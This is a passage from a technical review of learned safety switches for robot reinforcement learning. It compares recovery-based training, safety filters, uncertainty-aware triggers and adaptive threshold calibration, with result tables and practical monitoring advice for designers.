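Daneshmand and colleagues compared SafeExplorer with ordinary PPO and with PPO versions of two earlier methods. One relabels actions as Recovery RL does. The other, based on Yang and colleagues' work on legged robots, also subtracts a fixed penalty for each recovery step. All the methods with recovery used the same trigger and recovery policy. The table gives averages over ten training runs:

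| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Ant falls | Ant reward | Go1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no switch | 3,899 | 37,600 | 259 | 17,458 |
| PPO with relabelling | 1,298 | 51,987 | 76 | 1,753 |
| PPO with relabelling and penalty | 1,135 | 55,202 | 70 | 5,410 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 2,698 | 830 |

SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of about 255, 43 and 21 compared with PPO. Its reward was 3,855 on HalfCheetah, similar to PPO's, and 5,509 on Go1, the highest of any method. On Ant, where recovery is least reliable, the robot fell more often with either relabelling method than with PPO and no switch.

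The relabelling result doesn't count against Recovery RL itself, which uses an off-policy algorithm and a learned critic.

These counts leave out falls that happened while the recovery policy was being trained. When Daneshmand and colleagues count all of those falls against a single training run, the reductions shrink to factors of 21.3 on HalfCheetah, 2.0 on Ant and 2.8 on Go1. A designer who trains the recovery policy in simulation, or reuses it for many tasks, can get closer to the larger reductions.

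The masked gradient was not enough by itself, and with an ordinary learned value estimate it gave the lowest HalfCheetah reward of any version tested, 1,982. On Ant, imitating successful recoveries added 2,524 to the reward, and versions without this selective imitation reached the success level in at most two of ten runs. An uncorrected version that credited the executed recovery actions earned competitive rewards on HalfCheetah and Go1, but it had 3.4 to 11 times as many falls as SafeExplorer across the three robots.

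### Letting the safe region grow

A beginner policy needs a strict trigger, but a strict trigger prevents the robot from practising the faster or less upright movements that a good policy may need. SafeExplorer addresses this by enlarging the safe region during training. With $N$ updates in total, the radius at update $u$ is

$$
d(u) = d_0 + \frac{u-1}{N}\, d_{\max},
$$

where $d_0$ is a small starting radius and $d_{\max}$ sets how far it grows. Halfway through training, the robot can move about $d_{\max}/2$ further from upright than at the start before recovery takes over.

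A larger region also brings training closer to how the task policy would behave alone. Let $\beta$ be the share of time, weighted towards earlier steps, that the policy would spend outside the region without recovery. If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the policy's return alone differs from its return with recovery by at most

$$
\frac{2\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta.
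$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is informative only if $\beta$ is below 1%, because at higher values the limit exceeds the largest difference the rewards allow. The limit explains why enlarging the region can help, but it doesn't predict a real robot's performance.

On Ant, growing the radius steadily earned more reward than the other schedules Daneshmand and colleagues tested, including a constant radius. They chose the final radius for each robot without a systematic search, so a different value might have given better results.

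### Can a filtered policy be as good as any safe policy?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a *perfect* filter does not limit how good the task policy can become in the long run, though designers often assume that a switch does. Their proof starts from the largest set of states in which some controller can keep the robot safe forever. A perfect filter always outputs an action that is certain to keep the robot in this set, and it leaves every proposed action that already does so unchanged.

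The theorem has three parts. First, the robot never has a violation while training with such a filter. Second, any algorithm that would converge on an ordinary learning problem of the same type also converges with the filter in place. Third, if the trained policy's return in the filtered environment is within some margin of the best possible, then its return when run with the same filter is within that margin of the return of the best policy that never causes a violation.

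A perfect filter doesn't change anything a safe policy does, so every safe policy can earn its usual return in the filtered environment. The robot executes only safe actions there, whatever a policy proposes, so no policy can earn more than the best safe one. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy without it, though a policy that takes risks might earn more without the filter.

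The plug needs 8 mm to stop. A perfect filter would let it approach until the next action would make stopping impossible. A switch that triggers at 12 mm is not perfect because it blocks safe actions, such as a slow approach to a slot at 10 mm.

Learned switches can break several of the theorem's premises:

| Premise | How a learned switch can break it |
|---|---|
| The filter always keeps the robot in the safe set | The critic misses a danger, or recovery fails |
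| The filter leaves every safe action unchanged | The critic over-triggers |
| The filter, the robot's dynamics and the rewards stay the same | The critic or recovery policy keeps learning, or the robot wears |
| Every training episode starts in the safe set | The starting positions include irrecoverable states |

The theorem's premise that safety is certain is also hard to meet. If a walking robot has even a tiny chance of slipping and falling at every step, there may be no set of states in which safety is certain, and so no perfect filter. The theorem gives no estimate of how long training will take or how much an almost perfect filter reduces performance.

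Oh and colleagues tested learned approximations on a simulated car with two tasks. One filter used a learned critic to judge each action. The other simulated the action followed by a learned fallback policy, and permitted the action only if the car could then reach a known safe state, such as standing still. The simulation-based filter had no violations in five training runs per task. The critic-based filter had some, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered methods. The critic-based filter's result is encouraging for learned switches because it shows that a filter that doesn't meet the theorem's premises can still preserve task performance on some problems.

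### Training through a learned filter

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) also train a task policy through a learned filter, a network that uses a safety critic to correct each proposed action. The task policy learns from the task reward alone. They prove a version of the same theorem for a perfect filter, but say the result guarantees nothing about their learned filter.

One of their tests is simple enough to have a known best solution. An object on a line earns more reward the closer it gets to targets outside its permitted range, so the best safe policy stays near the boundary. Returns are negative, and higher is better:

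| Controller | Return | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Known best solution | −219.37 | 100% |
| Policy trained through an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH, learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| FAITH without training through the filter | −230.45 | 97.5% |

The exact filter barely reduced performance, as the theorem predicts, and the learned filter reduced it only slightly more. On a simulated car that earns reward by circling, the return fell from 19.20 to 8.96 when the task policy was not trained through the filter, and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower returns to the task policy no longer adapting to the filter's corrections.

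The benefit was less clear on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without entering areas reserved for people. Without a filter, the robot stayed out of these areas in 80.4% of runs and earned a return of 2,428. With FAITH, it stayed out in 99.95% of runs and kept 97% of the return. But with a simpler filter, added to a policy trained without one, it stayed out in 99.7% of runs with almost the same return as FAITH. When the robot was pushed at the start, it stayed out in 85.5% of runs with FAITH and 84.5% with the safest simple filter, while FAITH's return was about 30% lower. Zhang and colleagues explain that their robot gives up its balance and falls away from the protected area, which does not count as a violation in this task.

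*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) solves the credit problem differently. Its filter, for a four-legged robot navigating among obstacles, predicts whether the robot could still stop without a collision and changes the task policy's proposed action only as much as its safety condition requires. The program records the executed action, which produced the outcome. When it updates the task policy, it calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. The policy can therefore learn from the outcome even though the filter altered its proposal.

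This calculation had a large effect on success. One version left the filter out of the policy update and treated any change in the proposed action as an equal change in the executed action. Although the filter was identical, success on an unfamiliar map with narrower gaps fell from 88.6% to 41.6%.

The technique doesn't transfer directly to a switch that replaces actions outright. While recovery is in control, a small change to the task policy's proposed action usually doesn't affect the executed action, so the calculation gives the policy nothing to learn from.

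With SAFTER's filter, the robot also reached 90% training success in 30.6% fewer steps than with the same learning algorithm and no filter. With filters that checked only the current distance to obstacles, it needed slightly more steps than with no filter, so a filter's effect on learning depends on how well it identifies the actions worth blocking.

Cinun and Hu also tested a reward term that discourages corrections. It raised the success rate from 95.6% to 98.8% on a map similar to the training maps, but lowered it from 94.4% to 88.6% on the map with narrower gaps. Penalizing every correction can therefore make the policy worse where the task requires the robot to work close to obstacles.

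### Adding the filter only after training

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, compared training with a filter and adding the same filter afterwards. Two simulated four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second game, one robot attacks and the other defends. Each method played 31,200 matches per game against a pool of all the methods. The table shows the results for training with the filter and for two of the four alternatives, which end the episode at a violation or subtract a penalty for it:

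| Training method | Filter on in matches? | Race: wins | Race: safe | Attack–defence: wins | Attack–defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Ending the episode | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Ending the episode | Yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Violation penalty | No | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Violation penalty | Yes | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |

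In the race, adding the filter after training made both policies safer and barely changed how often they won. In the attack–defence game, the policy trained by ending episodes won 22 percentage points less often with the filter and was no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter interrupts it often.

On hardware, the policy trained with the filter reached the line in seven of ten attacks against a human, compared with five of ten for the best alternative. Ten trials each are too few to tell which policy is better, and the alternatives ran without a filter.

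This study is good evidence that designers who will use a filter should also train the policy with it. Wu and colleagues never tested the trained policy with its filter off, so the study does not show how well the policy performs alone.

### Policies that depend on recovery

A low violation rate during training can hide a task policy that fails without the switch. Suppose a policy would cause a violation in a share $D$ of runs if left alone. If the switch misses a share $m$ of these dangers, and recovery works in a share $c$ of the remaining cases, the violation rate with the switch on is

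$$
D\,\big[\,m + (1-m)(1-c)\,\big],
$$

ignoring any violations caused by unneeded recoveries. With recovery that works 97% of the time, two policies would compare as follows:

| | Policy that fails alone in 20% of runs | Policy that fails alone in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Switch misses no dangers | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| Switch misses 10% of dangers | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Switch off | 20% | 5% |

Both policies easily meet a 2% violation limit when the switch works perfectly. If the switch misses one unsafe state in ten, only the policy that is safer without the switch still meets the limit.

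A designer can measure this dependence by freezing the trained policy and running it in simulation from the same starting positions with the switch on and off. Cinun and Hu did this on SAFTER's training maps. Their robot reached its goal in 99.7% of runs with the filter and 95.1% without it. A policy trained with a filter that checked only the current distance succeeded in 90.1% of runs with the filter on and 76.6% with it off. SAFTER's policy had therefore learned much of the safe behaviour itself, but turning the filter off still raised its failure rate from 0.3% to 4.9%.

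Daneshmand and colleagues also switched recovery off after training. On Ant, the results were:

| Method | Reward without recovery | Falls without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| SafeExplorer | 3,124 | 90 |
| Next-best version of SafeExplorer | 1,215 | 460 |
| PPO | 299 | 939 |

With recovery turned off, SafeExplorer's final Ant policy earned more than the 2,698 it earned in training, though the training figure is an average over the last tenth of training. The two PPO versions of earlier methods earned only 83 and 70. SafeExplorer's policy had therefore learned to walk by itself, though it still fell sometimes. On Go1, SafeExplorer earned the highest reward of the methods tested without recovery, but less than it earned with recovery. The recovery policy was still in control on about 5% of steps at the end of Go1's training.

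The intervention rate is safer to measure on a physical robot, where turning recovery off could cause damage. A falling rate suggests that the task policy is learning to avoid danger. If the safe region is growing, however, the rate can fall simply because the switch triggers less readily, so the designer should compare policies at the same trigger setting.

If the switch will stay on during use, the task policy doesn't need to be safe on its own. Daneshmand and colleagues treat recovery as permanent, and Oh and colleagues assume in their theorem that the same filter runs during training and use. The measures that matter are then the violation rate and task success of the complete system.

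The task policy's dependence on recovery still matters if the critic may miss more dangers in new conditions, or if the recovery policy may work less well on a worn or heavily loaded robot. It also matters if an operator can turn the switch off, as F-16 pilots could, or if an engineer replaces the recovery policy.

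## Keeping the switch calibrated when conditions change

A threshold sweep finds settings that work with the objects, sensors and task policy used in the sweep. If any of these changes, the critic may score equally dangerous states differently, and the chosen threshold may then miss unsafe states or trigger the switch too often.

### How a shift moves the usable thresholds

In the constructed example, the robot had to succeed in at least 80% of runs and have violations in at most 2%. Thresholds from 0.28 to about 0.41 met both limits. Suppose the designer chose 0.3, and the robot then moves to a bench with different lighting.

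If the new camera images lower every risk score by 0.2, a state that used to score 0.5 now scores 0.3. The threshold of 0.3 then gives the results that 0.5 gave before, and the violation rate rises from 1.1% to 4.0%. If the new images instead raise every score by 0.1, the same threshold gives the results that 0.2 gave before, and success falls from 83% to 68%. The designer can correct either shift by raising or lowering the threshold with the scores, by the same amount.

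Moving the threshold doesn't help if the new conditions make safe and dangerous states harder to tell apart. Suppose someone adds unfamiliar cables, and the critic scores some harmless ones as dangerous and overlooks others that can snag the plug. A new sweep might then give these results:

| Threshold | Violations | Successes | Timeouts | Limit exceeded or missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 24% | 75.2% | Success |
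| 0.2 | 1.7% | 52% | 46.3% | Success |
| 0.3 | 3.2% | 69% | 27.8% | Both |
| 0.4 | 5.5% | 77% | 17.5% | Both |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 82% | 10.0% | Violations |
| Never trigger | 15.0% | 80% | 5.0% | Violations |

No threshold now meets both limits, because the violation limit requires one below about 0.22 and the success limit requires one above about 0.46. The robot needs a better critic, recovery policy or task policy to meet both.

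A shift can also make the task policy much worse. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, a policy that succeeded in 79% of simulated attempts under normal conditions succeeded in 64% when the objects were rearranged, 37% with sensor noise and 34% with a changed camera. A switch may save some runs that would have ended in a violation, but it can't finish a task that the policy can no longer do.

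Predictions of where an action leads can become inaccurate on new terrain. Ju and colleagues compared two critics for their simulated four-legged robot. One scored states and used a standard model of the robot's motion to predict the next state, while the other learned to score the state and action together. On uneven ground with stronger pushes, the standard model no longer matched the robot's motion, and the filter that used it performed clearly worse.

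An update to the task policy can also make the critic's scores wrong, even if nothing around the robot changes. The new policy may handle states that were dangerous under the old one, or take the robot into states the critic has little data on.

One precaution is to include varied conditions in the calibration data. *SAFECAST* (2026) does this for detectors that monitor a task policy's internal activity, which changes with the camera image, the wording of the instruction and the move from simulation to a real robot. Training and calibrating on deliberately altered runs improved detection under these shifts. Detection may still get worse under kinds of change that the altered runs didn't include.

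### Triggering when the critic lacks data

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, so more examples reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the world, so a critic trained on a thousand examples of plugs touching the edge of a slot may still be unable to predict which way the next one will slip.

SEVI, the switch Shithil and Liu developed for the USB arm, triggers recovery if either the risk or the epistemic uncertainty is too high:

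$$
\hat{Q}_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \ge \tau_{\text{risk}} \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a) \ge \tau_{\text{epi}}.
$$

Its critic outputs a best estimate of the risk along with three numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that describe how well the data support the estimate. The uncertainty is

$$
\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)},
$$

where $\nu$ acts roughly as a count of relevant evidence. With illustrative values of $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 3$, the uncertainty is 0.5 for $\nu = 1$ and 0.05 for $\nu = 10$. At the USB task's uncertainty threshold of 0.45, only the first triggers recovery.

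To check that this uncertainty reflects missing data, Shithil and Liu used a narrow gap on the motherboard where the robot tends to get stuck. They trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 failed runs from that gap and tested all of them on another 50. The uncertainty fell consistently as the number of training runs rose. This is good evidence that it reflects missing data for one familiar kind of failure, but it doesn't show how the critic responds to a new object.

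The next table compares the complete switch with other training methods. In each cell, the first figure is the final policy's success rate and the second is the number of unsafe events during training:

| Method | Block (simulated) | Nut (simulated) | USB (physical robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, no switch | 67% / 270 | 52% / 450 | 71% / 56 |
| SAC, no switch | 63% / 298 | 49% / 467 | 61% / 49 |
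| SAC with a violation penalty | 71% / 281 | 55% / 410 | 70% / 37 |
| Conventional critic with recovery | 75% / 220 | 61% / 358 | 68% / 35 |
| SEVI, risk trigger only | 77% / 234 | 63% / 360 | 66% / 32 |
| SEVI, risk or uncertainty | 81% / 154 | 67% / 310 | 83% / 15 |

SERL and SAC are reinforcement learning methods, and SEVI uses SERL to train its task policy. The last three rows use the same recovery policy. With only the risk trigger, SEVI did about as well as the conventional critic, so most of its advantage appeared when Shithil and Liu added the uncertainty trigger. On the USB task, adding that trigger cut unsafe events by 53% and raised success by 17 percentage points. Both differences are large compared with the variation between each method's three training sessions.

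Uncertainty alone was a poor trigger. Over the three tasks, the combined trigger had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. The table's counts imply about 695 events with uncertainty alone, 626 with risk alone and 479 with both. A likely reason is that a critic with plenty of data about a danger can predict with low uncertainty that an action is unsafe, so a switch that triggers only on uncertainty lets the action through.

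Shithil and Liu separately tested two types of recovery, and adding the uncertainty trigger helped with both. Unsafe events fell by roughly half, from 32 to 16 with recoveries that back away from a hard contact and from 33 to 15 with recoveries that free a stuck plug.

### When unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

*EqC* (2026) points out that a robot can often work safely in a scene it has never seen, so a detector that flags unfamiliar observations can call for a human takeover while the robot is doing well. Robots also fail in familiar scenes, for example when an object slips or the arm blocks the camera.

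Combining two triggers with "or" can increase false alarms. If a risk trigger interrupts 10% of safe runs and an uncertainty trigger interrupts a different 15%, the combination interrupts 25%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* notes the same drawback for its pair of detectors.

SEVI's results show the opposite but can't settle the question. On recorded USB runs with unfamiliar objects and cables, the version without uncertainty left 64% of safe runs uninterrupted, and the full version left 91%. The block and nut tasks show similar increases, from 72% to 88% and from 54% to 83%. As with the familiar USB runs, adding the second trigger can't by itself reduce alarms, and Shithil and Liu don't explain what did.

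The full version did not treat everything unfamiliar as unsafe. The altered USB scenes scored above 8.5 on a standard measure of distance in the critic's internal features, while familiar ones averaged about 1.2. The switch still did not trigger on most safe runs, though it also missed many of the failing ones. The researchers tested these shifts only on recorded runs, separately from training, so there are no figures for how often the robot would have finished its task in the altered scenes.

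Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measured the effect with the filter in control. They extended the reachability filter that learns from camera images by adding a second kind of failure, in which the world model can't reliably predict what an action will do. The critic is then used to find actions that avoid both known failures and unfamiliar situations. Several networks predict the next state, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty.

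The task was again to pull the middle block from a stack of three in simulation. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| Filter | Finished safely | Failed | Timed out | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Also avoids epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Also avoids total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

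Avoiding epistemic uncertainty prevented a third of the remaining failures, but the filter intervened about five times as often and more runs timed out. The last filter used a measure that combines uncertainty from missing data with ordinary randomness, and the robot finished less often than with no filter. A filter that triggers on uncertainty therefore needs a measure that separates the two.

The choice of uncertainty threshold matters as much as the choice of uncertainty measure. Seo and colleagues tested different thresholds on a simulated car whose training data contained no failures. At the calibrated threshold, the critic detected 95% of unsafe states and raised false alarms on 7% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut false alarms to 2% but also cut detection to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 from the calibrated value increased false alarms to 15% and barely improved detection.

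Seo and colleagues calibrated the threshold only on familiar runs. This guarantees a limit on false alarms in similar runs, but not in new scenes. Their method also assumes that no unexpected visual distractions appear while the robot is working.

### Adjusting the safety margin from recent errors

Setting a threshold once by conformal prediction, as Shojaei did for the spacecraft's recovery deadline, relies on new runs resembling the recorded ones. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore treats its threshold as a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee.

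*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) keeps adjusting the calibration as new data arrive. The method adds an error margin to each prediction, widens the margin when the true value falls outside it, and slowly narrows it otherwise. In tests on stock market volatility, a margin calibrated without this feedback failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive margin did not.

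Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply the method to a safety switch and call the result ACoFi. With high scores meaning danger, each step works as follows:

1. The critic predicts the risk of the task policy's proposed action.
2. The switch adds the current margin and triggers recovery if the total exceeds the trigger threshold.
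3. The robot acts, and the critic revises its risk estimate for that action using the new state.
4. The switch records how far the first estimate was too low, or 0 if it wasn't.
5. If this underestimate is larger than the margin, the switch counts an error.
6. The switch updates the margin.

The update uses a target error rate $\alpha$ and a step size $\lambda$. Write $\text{err}_t$ for 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. Then

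$$
\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),
$$

and the new margin is just large enough to cover all but a share $\alpha_{t+1}$ of past underestimates. Huriot and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$ in their first simulation. Suppose $\alpha_t$ is also 0.2, the trigger threshold is 0.3, and the nine underestimates so far, in order of size, are 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12. Counting one extra place for the next value, as the method requires, the margin is the eighth, 0.08. The switch therefore triggers when the predicted risk exceeds 0.22.

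| Next underestimate | Error? | New $\alpha_t$ | New margin | Switch triggers above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Yes | 0.2 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.03 | No | 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

One error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each step without an error raises it by 0.01, so four good steps cancel one error. After five errors in a row, $\alpha_t$ reaches 0 and the switch hands control to recovery whatever the predicted risk. (ACoFi's exact rule also includes a small term for how close the robot already is to danger.)

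A larger step size makes the switch react faster to a shift but makes the margin fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 for the stock market. With that step size, a single error would lower $\alpha_t$ by only 0.004, which may be too slow an adjustment for a robot that has just met a new obstacle.

### What ACoFi's guarantee covers

Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error rate approaches the target whatever the data look like. After $T$ steps, the difference between the two is at most

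$$
\frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda}{T\lambda}.
$$

With ACoFi's settings and a starting value $\alpha_1$ of 0.2, this is $17/T$. After 1,000 steps, the error rate is at most 21.7%, but in a single 120-step attempt with the USB arm it could be as high as 34%. Huriot and colleagues suggest carrying the adaptation over from one task to the next when the source of the errors is the same, so that early tasks calibrate the switch for later ones.

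The guarantee limits how often the critic's revised estimate is worse than the margin allowed for. Huriot and colleagues call it soft because it does not limit violations. If the error rate averages 20% over a run, all of those errors could occur at the most dangerous moments. The method also does not certify the recovery policy, which may fail even when the switch triggers in time.

The method can also miss errors when the critic can't detect a hazard. Suppose the plug approaches a new component that the critic doesn't recognize. The critic predicts a risk of 0.05 at every step, and its revised estimate is also 0.05 because the new image contains nothing it has learned to treat as dangerous. The switch counts no errors and gradually narrows its margin until the collision. Huriot and colleagues assume that the critic's errors tend to accompany real changes in safety, and the method's usefulness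 depends on how well that assumption holds.

### ACoFi against a fixed threshold

In the first simulation, a car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The researchers trained the critic at constant speed, then added random changes to speed, steering or both. Runs took about 600 steps. In the table, an unsafe step is one on which the critic's own estimate was beyond the chosen limit:

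| Conditions | Unsafe steps, no switch | Unsafe steps, fixed | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Recovery steps, fixed | Recovery steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

Every car reached all five goals, so ACoFi's extra interventions did little harm here. However, Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with only one fixed threshold. A stricter fixed threshold would also have triggered more often and might have prevented as many unsafe steps.

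The second simulation gives stronger evidence for adapting the margin. A car used camera images to find its way to a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The critic had learned from the task policy's own runs, and the switch took the car into different states, where the critic was less accurate. Each run lasted 1,000 steps:

| Controller | Unsafe steps | Recovery steps | Goals reached |
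|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, target error rate 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, target error rate 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, target error rate 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At a target of 0.2, ACoFi had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold and used recovery almost the same amount, so it apparently triggered at better moments, not just more often. But with either switch, the car reached less than a quarter of the goals it reached without one. None of these settings would be usable if the designer needed the car to reach three goals per run.

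Both tables count unsafe steps using the critic's estimate, which ACoFi also uses to adjust its margin. The results therefore don't show how often the cars hit anything.

### Tightening the threshold in riskier surroundings

A switch can also adapt to its sensor readings instead of waiting for errors. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) gives a simulated car a risk budget for each run. At each step, the threshold is the remaining budget divided by the remaining steps, and the switch lowers it further in dense or rapidly changing traffic. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the threshold starts at 0.1. If the car has used 8 by the halfway point, the threshold drops to 2/50, or 0.04.

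Averaged over four driving tasks, the collision rate fell from 8.2% without a switch to 0.7% with one. Tomashevskiy did not test a fixed threshold, so the result doesn't show how much the adaptation contributed. The paper reports collisions, proximity and distance, but not task success. That omission matters because a car that has used up its budget gets a threshold of 0, and the switch then blocks every action with any estimated risk.

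### Sensor noise, delay and crowding

Sensor noise can cause both errors even if the threshold stays the same. A distance reading that is too short can trigger a needless recovery, and one that is too long can hide a danger. Delay mostly causes missed or late alarms when the robot is approaching an obstacle. If the USB plug moves 4 mm per step towards the keep-out region and its position reading is two steps old, the plug is 8 mm closer to the region than the switch calculates. Deliberately corrupted sensor data can also cause either error.

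Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, tested these effects on a simulated humanoid robot. SPARK is a benchmark for humanoid safety, and its filters use hand-designed formulas instead of learned critics. They also correct the robot's commands and don't hand over to a recovery policy. For crowding, the number of time steps in collision was:

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
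|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |

Four filters that looked equally safe with five obstacles differed greatly in safety with thirty. With every filter, the robot's hand also ended up further from its target as the number of obstacles increased. Some collision counts dropped when the number of obstacles rose from 15 to 30, which suggests that the particular layout had a large effect.

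The best filter also depended on the kind of disturbance. The potential field filter, which pushes the robot away from nearby obstacles, got much worse with low and medium sensor noise but had the fewest collisions when readings were delayed. The control barrier function and sublevel safe set filters stayed fairly stable under noise.

Ghosh and colleagues call these results preliminary. They studied one benchmark task and had the resources for only a few runs, and their work has not yet been peer reviewed. The numbers don't apply to learned switches, but the tests are a useful example for designers, who can add noise, delay and obstacles in simulation and repeat the sweep before the robot meets those conditions.

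### Monitoring a switch in use

For every step, the robot should log the risk score, the uncertainty, the threshold, the task policy's proposed action and the controller in charge. For every run, it should log the outcome, the time spent in recovery, and any violation and whether an alarm preceded it. The log should also include the versions of the critic and both policies, along with any change to the cameras, gripper or workspace, because without this information nobody can trace a change in the results to its cause.

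The designer can then compare recent runs with the runs that confirmed the threshold:

| Change in the log | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| More violations with no earlier alarm | More missed unsafe states | Scores in the steps before each violation |
| More violations after an alarm | Late alarms or weaker recovery | How often recovery works at several trigger distances |
| More interventions and timeouts, no more violations | Over-triggering, or a task policy that now needs more rescues | Restarts in simulation with the switch off |
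| Fewer interventions, more violations | Risk scores have fallen | Scores of known dangerous states |
| Fewer interventions, no more violations or timeouts | The task policy has probably improved | Whether a stricter or looser threshold would now work better |
| Higher scores or uncertainty in successful runs | More false alarms are likely soon | What is new in the camera images |

Over-triggering usually shows up sooner than missed dangers. In the constructed example, raising all the scores by 0.1 increases timeouts from 15.9% to 31.4% of runs. Investigating after 24 timeouts in 100 runs would catch the change about 96% of the time. Lowering all the scores by 0.2 increases violations from 1.1% to 4.0%. Investigating after four violations in 100 runs would catch the drop only 57% of the time, with a similar false alarm rate. The designer therefore shouldn't wait for violations to accumulate.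 Replaying a fixed set of recorded failures through the new camera or critic can reveal lower scores without another accident.

The designer should repeat the sweep after any change to either policy, the critic, the sensors, the load, the terrain or the set of objects, and whenever one of the harmful patterns above appears in the logs. Ordinary wear can gradually shift the results, so the confirmation runs are also worth repeating at regular intervals.

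A new sweep doesn't always require a new critic. *AnySafe* (2025) proves that, for reachability critics, changing the safety margin before training has the same effect as moving the threshold afterwards, provided the critic solves its equation exactly. For example, if the critic's score is a distance in millimetres, a designer who wants the robot to stay 5 mm further from an obstacle can keep the same critic and shift the threshold by 5 mm so that the switch triggers earlier. Real critics contain errors, so test runs still have to confirm the new setting.

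If the sweep finds no usable setting, the new runs can help retrain the critic or improve the policies. *SAFECAST* suggests adding human interventions to the training and calibration data. Someone has to judge whether each intervention was needed, because a critic trained to treat every past alarm as a real danger would learn to repeat its own false alarms.
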